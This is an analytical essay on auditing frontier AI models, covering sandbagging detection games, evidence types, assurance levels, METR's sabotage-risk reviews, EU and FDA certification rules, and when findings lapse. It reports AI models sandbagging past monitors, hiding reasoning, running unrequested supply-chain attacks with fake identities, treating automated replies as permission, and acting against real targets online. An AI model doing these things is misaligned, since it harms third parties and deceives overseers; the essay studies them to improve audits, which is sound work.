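When the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, the result is 1 and the audit provides no information. When f is larger, a clean audit is evidence of a defect. This happened in the second phase of the sandbagging game, when the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers but still accused two of three honest models. One of the two models it cleared, Maple and Oak, was a sandbagger, so sandbaggers made up 50% of the cleared models, compared with 40% of the original five.

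The 42% in the first example is also a generous reading of Anthropic's result. Anthropic's agent solved the same game, with a single model and a single hidden goal, 42% of the time. It would find 42% of all defects only if they were, on average, as hard to find as that goal.

Repeating a weak audit greatly reduces the risk only if later audits can find the defects that earlier ones missed. If each audit had an independent 42% chance of finding any defect, two clean audits would lower the risk of a defect from 10% to 3.6%, and five would lower it to below 1%. But suppose half of all defects are easy enough for the audit to find 84% of the time, and it can never find the other half. The average detection rate is still 42%, and one clean audit still leaves a risk of about 6%, but no number of repeats will lower the risk below about 5%.

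The AuditBench results look more like this second case. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read reports from Petri, a different auditing program, it found the habit of agreeing in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in only 37. It had relied on the reports and explored less for itself. Auditors would probably gain more by running two different methods separately and keeping the findings of both than by running either one twice.

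### Planted flaws and natural ones

These calculations are useful only if auditors find natural defects about as often as planted ones. There are good reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that auditors find natural defects more often and others less often.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of narrow training, which can leave recognisable traces inside a model. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model whose hidden ability is unlocked by a password may reveal it more readily than one that sandbags for reasons of its own, which might resist efforts to draw the ability out. Auditors in an auditing game also know that somebody has probably planted something, while a real auditor who has examined 20 sound models in a row may not look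 as hard at the next one.

Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. A red team tries to beat the auditors, whereas nobody is trying to hide a flaw that arises by accident. Cedar and Oak had learned exactly when to fail, so they did not have to think about it. A model whose sandbagging was not planted might have to work out when to fail, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. That reasoning would help auditors less if it were misleading. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which advanced models sandbagged without being caught by a monitor of their reasoning 16–36% of the time.

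Evaluators can plant flaws in several ways and measure how much the detection rate changes. AuditBench does this, and its average detection rates of 22% and 51% for the same 14 behaviours suggest that a single figure would be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which way of planting flaws best represents future models. An auditor could therefore report the whole range, and a cautious buyer would use the lowest figure.

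Finding a planted flaw can also serve as a minimum standard for an audit. An audit that misses an open saboteur can't be trusted to rule out a subtle one, so failing an easy test is very informative even if passing it is not. Treutlein and colleagues designed their test as this kind of minimum standard, and they claim only that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

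Auditors can also check their methods against flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic says its red-teaming agent found natural behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state, that the company then described in its report on Claude 4. This shows that the agent can find more than planted flaws, but not how many natural ones it missed.

A method that ecologists use to count fish could give a rough estimate of how many flaws auditors miss. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. The first finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. The second team has apparently found 40% of the flaws, so its eight suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves about six undiscovered. However, if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

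Auditors may also get better at the games without getting better at audits. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop its investigator and to score it, and warns that the score may be unrepresentative as a result. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued for measuring progress in auditing by rising scores. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Ngo has a point about discovering unknown kinds of defect, but for known kinds a buyer needs a detection rate, and I can't see how auditors could supply one without keeping score. They could reduce the risk of improving only at the games by using new flaws for each assessment, planted by a team that has no part in building the auditing tools.

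Even a perfect score would not cover everything, because theoretical work shows that some planted defects are undetectable by any efficient test.

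## What can be established without full inspection

A defect that no test of a model's answers can find may still have left evidence elsewhere, such as in the training records or in what someone who worked on the model remembers. Outside evaluators rarely see all of this evidence, so they combine several incomplete sources and decide how far to trust what the developer tells them.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

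The most direct evidence is the model's outputs, its answers and actions. In the water company test, they show that the model got through six of 40 simulated networks. Evaluators with black-box access see little besides these outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

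Evaluators cannot be sure from outputs alone which model produced them. According to Brundage and colleagues, some providers have switched to weaker models when their systems were overloaded, without telling evaluators, and some have updated a model partway through an evaluation. If either happened during the water company test, the 15% success rate would combine results from two models.

Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which helps evaluators assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 times, evaluators who can only sample answers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer by running it through the model once, although this misses other wordings.

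With white-box access, evaluators can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They might find signs that the model recognises a test, or a capability that never appeared in its answers. But activations are hard to interpret. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's detectors reacted to double negatives as well as to deception. Even a full understanding of one model's activations would not reveal a more dangerous version that the company hasn't mentioned.

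Training records can point to defects that tests miss. They might show that the developer removed material about industrial control systems from the training data, or accidentally included the test questions. Evaluators can then decide where to look harder. But the records don't show what the model learned, since it may have inferred a removed fact from others that remained.

Interviews are better for finding defects in an organisation. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, US regulators had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. No test of the aircraft would have revealed that. But employees can't report a defect they don't know about, and a company can steer an interviewer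 towards people who will say what it wants.

The easiest evidence to obtain is a statement from the developer. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement can cover things an evaluator cannot learn any other way, such as whether the company has ever got a better score from the same model, but its reliability depends on what the company knows and how honest it is.

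### What a model writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text (the chain of thought) can explain a result. A model that fails to attack a simulated network may have written that it couldn't find the pump controls, or that it should stop because the attack would be illegal. The output might look the same in both cases, but only in the first does the model lack the skill.

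Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. Evaluators who find that a model has written a plan to deceive them have found a serious problem. If the model writes nothing suspicious, it may have had no such plan, or it may not have needed to write the plan down. Most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers but can work out 7 × 8 in their heads. Similarly, a model may need to plan complicated sabotage in writing but be able to recognise a test without writing anything.

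A main point of disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was how well Claude Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model could not do so reliably on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument didn't extend to simple reasoning about bad goals or about being in a test. METR considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reassurance that will weaken as models improve.

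Training can also make the text misleading. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, and in either case its reasoning will not mention cheating. Evaluators therefore need to know how the developer trained the model before they can judge how far to rely on its reasoning as evidence. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that nobody had directly trained the reasoning to win people's approval, that METR was seeing the original text rather than a summary, and that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible words.

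In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading it. So evaluators can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next. They would need to test the monitor on each new model, for instance by planting misconduct and counting how often the monitor detects it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access to detect test awareness that the reasoning doesn't show.

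### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit can support. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. This is their scheme as of January 2026:

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
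|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | API access to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; its reasoning text; some internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, incident records and samples of training logs; interviews across the company | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident records of computing; inspections at short notice; several independent teams |
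| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the areas examined; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |
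| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Possible already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The dates for the top two levels also assume that significant investment begins soon.

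### Why mistakes are easier to catch than lies

An auditor at the lower levels mostly examines what the company provides. That works reasonably well against mistakes, because a company can't hide a mistake it doesn't know about. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 safety records contain errors. An auditor who picks 60 records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. But if the developer knows which 50 are bad and withholds them, the auditor could read all the remaining 950 and find nothing wrong.

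Outside reviews in other industries have also missed deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting it. A French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while an outside assessor approved its quality system.

To catch a lie, an auditor needs evidence that the company can't easily control. One proposal is compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. If its chips ran for a total of seven million hours in a month, and its declared training runs and products account for only five million, the company has to explain the other two million. A dishonest company could also falsify the total, so AAL-4 adds tamper-evident records and physical checks of the hardware.

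At AAL-2, auditors can already make some lies harder to tell by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and comparing statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading developers, reports that repeating tests often reveals subtle problems, such as programming errors or results that depend on small changes in wording. A reviewer who reads only the description of a test can judge whether the test was sensible, but will miss mistakes in how the company ran it.

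### An early audit at the lowest level

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, including planting flaws in code and poisoning the training data of future models.

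The review began on 20 August 2025, and METR published it ten weeks later. METR read the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review of it, and sample data from earlier tests of the model. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. METR can't publish the answers, but as a precaution it asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read them, so that many people could notice a false answer.

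In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This shows that even a limited audit can uncover a mistake, in this case an apparently honest one, when the auditor asks a precise question about something its conclusion depends on.

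The correction still came from Anthropic. If the company had repeated its first answer, METR might have had no way to find out that it was wrong. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates mattered to METR's view of the model's abilities. METR had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had interviewed only one by publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but a single interview is very little protection against a company that wants to mislead.

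METR's review improved Anthropic's argument. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

In March 2026 METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody had it when deciding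 whether to release the model, and it provides little information about failures that stay hidden until someone looks for them.

### Access before and after 2026

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. Developers rarely if ever showed them training data, reasoning text or a model's internals. Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

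A few evaluators have since gained much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public products, because it depends on what the companies do internally.

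The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 go further still, but METR's brief test of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that ordinary testing before a release has changed much less. Deep access also remains voluntary for developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that will need access again next year has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

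These arrangements also show a weakness of summarising several things in one number, as the four levels do. METR's staff at Anthropic can look across much of the company, which resembles AAL-3 and is broader than AAL-2 would suggest. But AAL-3 would overstate the depth of their access, because they can't see the models' architecture, which Brundage and colleagues include in white-box access. Reporting the duration, access and independence separately, next to the overall level, would be more informative.

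The field hasn't settled its vocabulary either. In the same month that Brundage and colleagues proposed their levels, Charnock and colleagues proposed three "Access Levels", which describe only what an evaluator receives. They suggest that these match three standards of access in the European Code of Practice: "best practice" (black-box), "the state of the art" (gray-box) and "more innovative" processes (white-box). The Code doesn't say this. Charnock and colleagues also class reasoning text as black-box access, while a table in Brundage and colleagues' paper classes it as gray-box. A reader who sees "black-box" or "gray-box" in an audit report therefore still has to check what the evaluators saw.

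### When a European assessor may open the model

The EU's AI Act has a more formal answer to the question of access, at least for some of the systems it calls high-risk. Under Annex VII, a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved, assesses the developer's quality management and the technical documentation of the system. As adopted in 2024, the annex gives the assessor access in stages:

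1. The assessor examines the documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it also gets full access to the data that the developer used to train and test the system.
2. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the assessor must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It may examine the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only if this is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. All other reasonable means must have been exhausted and proved insufficient, and the assessor must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

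This order protects developers from unnecessary intrusion, and the first two stages may well be enough for many systems. But it works poorly for hidden defects. If a model has a backdoor that ordinary tests can't trigger, the documents and test results will look fine, and the assessor will have no obvious reason to ask for more access.

An assessor could argue that outputs can never be enough to assess some requirements, such as resistance to tampering, and so ask for the model even when nothing looks wrong. The wording seems to allow this, since it refers to assessing conformity and doesn't require the assessor to suspect a defect. Developers might not accept that reading.

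The rule also applies narrowly. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition, which need assessment by a notified body unless the developer fully applies recognised standards. The 2024 text also extended the access rule to AI in products that already need outside approval under certain other EU laws. A general-purpose model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra doesn't go through the procedure in its own right.

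Assessors have had little chance to use the rule so far. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### The developers' case for restricting access

Developers have serious reasons to limit what outsiders see, and the first is security. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards has information that criminals would want. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards, and a careless one could let an attacker in. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards.

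The second reason is trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities alone. Evaluators also work for competing companies, and even an honest evaluator may unintentionally carry ideas between them.

The third reason is the time and resources it requires. The Frontier Model Forum says that fully repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing, and may be impossible if the tests depend on secret methods or on equipment that the developer can't share securely. It also says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Longer evaluations occupy the developer's staff and may delay a release.

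The usual reply to the first two objections is that an evaluator can use a model's internals without removing them from the developer's control. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved kinds of analysis through an API, or have them work in its offices on monitored computers. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Temporary accounts and records of every file opened reduce the risk further.

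Some of the more ambitious tools aren't ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets a developer and an evaluator work together without seeing each other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Evaluators need this protection too, because a company that trains on their questions could spoil the test for every later model. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise they won't do this.

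Developers could also rely more on internal auditors who report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that using internal auditors exposes fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm but raises more doubts about independence. They suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists who see only what their task requires. This arrangement may help a board find mistakes, but it's unlikely to satisfy anyone who distrusts the board itself.

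Cost seems the weakest of the three objections for the largest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which Illinois will require an audit, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue, plus staff time. A delayed release could cost far more, but a developer can reduce the delay by bringing evaluators in while it is still training the model. The evaluators would then have to check that the finished version had not changed too much.

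Security is a better reason to refuse one kind of access than to refuse all access. A developer that won't let model weights leave its premises can still give an evaluator access on site. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. An auditor who relies on the company's assurances instead should at least tell readers which conclusions depend on them.

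## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

An auditor who tests one version of a model under one set of conditions can vouch only for that version under those conditions. Most people who rely on the finding will read only a sentence or two of it, perhaps months later, after the developer has changed the model or sold it for a new use. They need to know what the test conditions were and whether they still hold.

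### What a statement of scope has to name

A test by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026 is a good model. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in, and told AI models to take control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. The institute spent much of its report on the limits of the result, and from it a reader can fill in every item that a statement of scope needs:

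| What to name | The Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Tools | A computer running Kali Linux, a system for security testing, with network access but no passwords for the target |
| Conditions of use | A small network with automated protection, but no cloud services, real users or staff to respond to an attack |
| Threat | A model working alone to obtain one administrator's scrambled password |
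| Effort | For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 attempts, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Date | Published 1 December 2026; the network's software updates dated from before September |
| Not examined | How much the models could help a human attacker; whether they could evade a security team |

The institute also reported that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the network easier to attack than intended. Anyone who compares a later model's result with this one will need to account for the error.

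People can easily misread the safeguards entry. A model that passes a test with its filters off still gives customers some protection if the filters fail, while a pass with the filters on may depend entirely on them. An attack that succeeds with the filters on shows a problem in the product itself, but one that succeeds with them off may never reach a customer.

The water company test can show how much the wording matters. A developer could summarise an invented result like this:

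> Independent experts tested Model X and found no dangerous cyber capability.

A stronger version of the same conclusion would be:

> Four evaluators tested version 3.1 of Model X through an API from 2 to 27 March 2026. They switched its cyber filters off and gave it a web browser, standard hacking tools and $200 of computing per attempt. They wanted to know whether five criminals with ordinary programming skills could use it to get from a water company's office computers to its pump controls. The model got through two of 40 simulated networks. The true rate on such networks is probably between 1% and 17%, below the 20% threshold. The evaluators did not retrain the model, test whether it could trick employees, or examine versions that only the developer's staff use. This finding lapses if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, or if anyone gets it through 20% of such networks.

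Someone could quote the first version for years about any later release of Model X, with any tools. From the second, a buyer can see that version 3.2 is not covered, and an insurer worried about fraudulent emails can see that nobody tested for them. The second version is much narrower, but readers can rely on it, and other evaluators could repeat the work.

Evaluators find it hardest to write about what they did not examine, because doing so reveals gaps in their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a good example of such a disclosure from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes while it reasons. It also said that it had not directly tested whether Astra evades monitors, had not managed to test the model on longer tasks as an agent, and made no claims about how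 easy the model is to monitor overall.

### Attacks in 29.2% of runs

The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra for a different kind of misbehaviour before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The tests were simulated, and the model's cyber classifiers were off.

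The result shows that the underlying model can, and sometimes will, carry out such an attack without being asked. Astra did so more often than two earlier models in the same simulation. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, but the test did not measure how well they do so, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. If the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the rate in the same situation would fall to about 0.3%, and if they stopped half, it would be about 15%. OpenAI's own tests give some reason for caution about monitoring, because when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, the model sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert level, which calls the security team.

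The rate also depends on the instructions. When the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. The model may have noticed that the environment was simulated, which could have raised or lowered the rate. The institute called this the main limitation of its results.

A second set of results seems to contradict the first, in which Astra behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Astra on tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 0.06% and 0.13%.

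Both results can be right, because the conditions were so different. A company that wants help with ordinary programming should probably give more weight to OpenAI's figures, and one that plans to let an agent probe networks for weaknesses should give more weight to the institute's. Socket, which sells security software, says OpenAI's findings do not establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment. A certificate for "GPT-6 Astra" that did not name the use would mislead one of the two companies.

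### Four errors of generalisation

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a finding about one part of a company can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest, and the 2026 tests provide an example of each.

If auditors examine only a company's best-behaved system, readers may assume that its other systems behave the same way. An auditor who had run the supply-chain test only on GPT-5.5 would have seen no attacks and might have reported that OpenAI's models do not carry them out. A company that chooses which system to submit can cause this error on purpose.

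The configuration may also drift after the audit as staff change settings, tools or filters one at a time. In its tests of Astra, the UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. If an auditor had approved a monitor that reads those summaries, and they stopped arriving a month later, the monitor would have almost nothing to read even though neither it nor the model had changed.

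Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, as most people would want an agent to do. An automated system then replied that it should use its best judgement, which is a reasonable reply to an agent stuck on a harmless detail. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who checked the agent and the reply system separately could have passed both.

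The fourth error is to assume that a company with a well-protected product protects its internal systems equally well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have covered them. Evaluators' tests can also lack a product's protections. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of 122 runs of a security challenge in July, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that no customer could buy. OpenAI says the institute had turned off Sol's classifiers to measure its underlying capability, and had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

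### Fixed terms and substantial modifications

Even an accurate certificate goes out of date. Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits how long the certificates that notified bodies issue for high-risk systems can last. The limit is five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and four years for the uses that the Act itself lists. The notified body can extend a certificate by up to the same period after a reassessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline.

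AI changes a lot in four years. A four-year certificate issued the week OpenAI launched ChatGPT would have expired the week GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy. The rule about changes therefore matters more than the fixed term.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change the developer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a notified body certifies a facial recognition system that picks out banned supporters at football grounds. If the developer starts selling it to shops to find suspected thieves, the purpose has changed and the system needs a new assessment. If the developer replaces the model and the new one makes more mistakes in poor light, compliance is in doubt. Moving the system to a faster server would probably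 not count as a substantial modification.

If a notified body issued the certificate, the developer must tell it about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The developer still has to recognise that a change could matter, which is easier when the system is given a new purpose than when retraining fixes one fault and creates another unnoticed.

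The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of that exception for medical devices. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If a later change is consistent with the plan, the manufacturer can make it without a new application.

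The plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a set of scans not used in training. Only a retrained version that meets this threshold can go to hospitals straight away. Using the program on children would be outside the plan, so the usual rules on new applications would apply.

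The law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. Section 515C requires them to compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version later modified under a change control plan.

A plan like this would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance which abilities a round of training will change. A developer could still choose the tests beforehand. For example, it might agree that any new version can be released if it breaks into fewer than 5% of a fresh set of simulated water company networks, given the same tools and at least as much computing power as before. This would work for a known danger but not for one that first appears in the new version, so the plan would also need some open-ended testing.

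### "Similarly safe" models

General-purpose models get no certificates under the AI Act. The nearest equivalent is the Model Report, in which signatories of the Code of Practice argue to the EU's AI Office that a model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires signatories to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this argument. Examples include further training, new tools, a new kind of use, and a serious incident with the model or a similar one. A better testing method can also count, so a report may need updating even if the model hasn't changed.

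A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the market, though it can reuse any parts that still apply. If it discovers a problem afterwards, such as a new technique for getting past the safeguards, it should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", for which the Code does not set a number of days. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month.

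A signatory can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for each of the risks it has identified. On the same grounds, it may be excused from using outside evaluators before release and from giving them free access afterwards. Appendix 2 of the Code sets three main conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The signatory has to justify all this in its Model Report.

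The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because scarce evaluators would otherwise spend weeks on systems that can do nothing new. But its conditions depend on what the developer already knows, and lightweight benchmarks mostly measure ability. Astra looked safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Codex tasks, and it took a special simulation by an outside institute to show that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol. A developer that uses the exemption looks less closely for this kind of difference, which would disqualify the model.

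Small differences can also accumulate. If each of ten new models scored one point higher than the last, and the developer compared each one only with its predecessor, the tenth would be ten points above the model that evaluators had examined. A rule like the FDA's, which always requires a comparison with the original version, would prevent this.

### Findings that lapse automatically

Under the AI Act and the Code, someone, often an employee of the developer, has to decide whether a change is material. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and conditions explicitly, and that they be "automatically deprecated" when an important assumption stops being true. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, do extra reviews after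 new releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a model's settings.

One way to automate the decision would be to compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, instructions, filters and list of tools, and treat the certificate as valid only while the fingerprint matches. This would catch every change to them, including a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions. Certificates would lapse so often that people would soon ignore the check.

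Monitoring the model's behaviour allows more change before the certificate lapses. Suppose an auditor found that a model wrongly answers 2% of a certain kind of forbidden request. An automated check could send the model 500 such requests every day and suspend the certificate if the model answered more than 20. An unchanged model would exceed that limit by chance about once in two years. If the true rate rose to 5%, the model would exceed it on about four days out of five. But the check covers only the requests it sends, and a developer that knew which ones they were could make sure the model always refused them.

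Any such scheme requires evaluators to record their conditions in a form that others can check, and at present they rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined published information on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one standard record. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

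For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to compare it with. Where several organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Without knowing the settings, nobody can tell whether the model changed, the tests differed or somebody made a mistake.

Reuel and colleagues replace the usual "model X scored Y on benchmark Z" with a five-level path, from a family of benchmarks down to a particular part of one and its scoring rule. They also match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". An optional field records whether a model or benchmark is still in use, out of date or replaced. That is a start on an expiry date, but it does not show whether a particular safety finding still applies. Their format also accepts incomplete records, which makes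 people more likely to use it but leaves the gaps in place.

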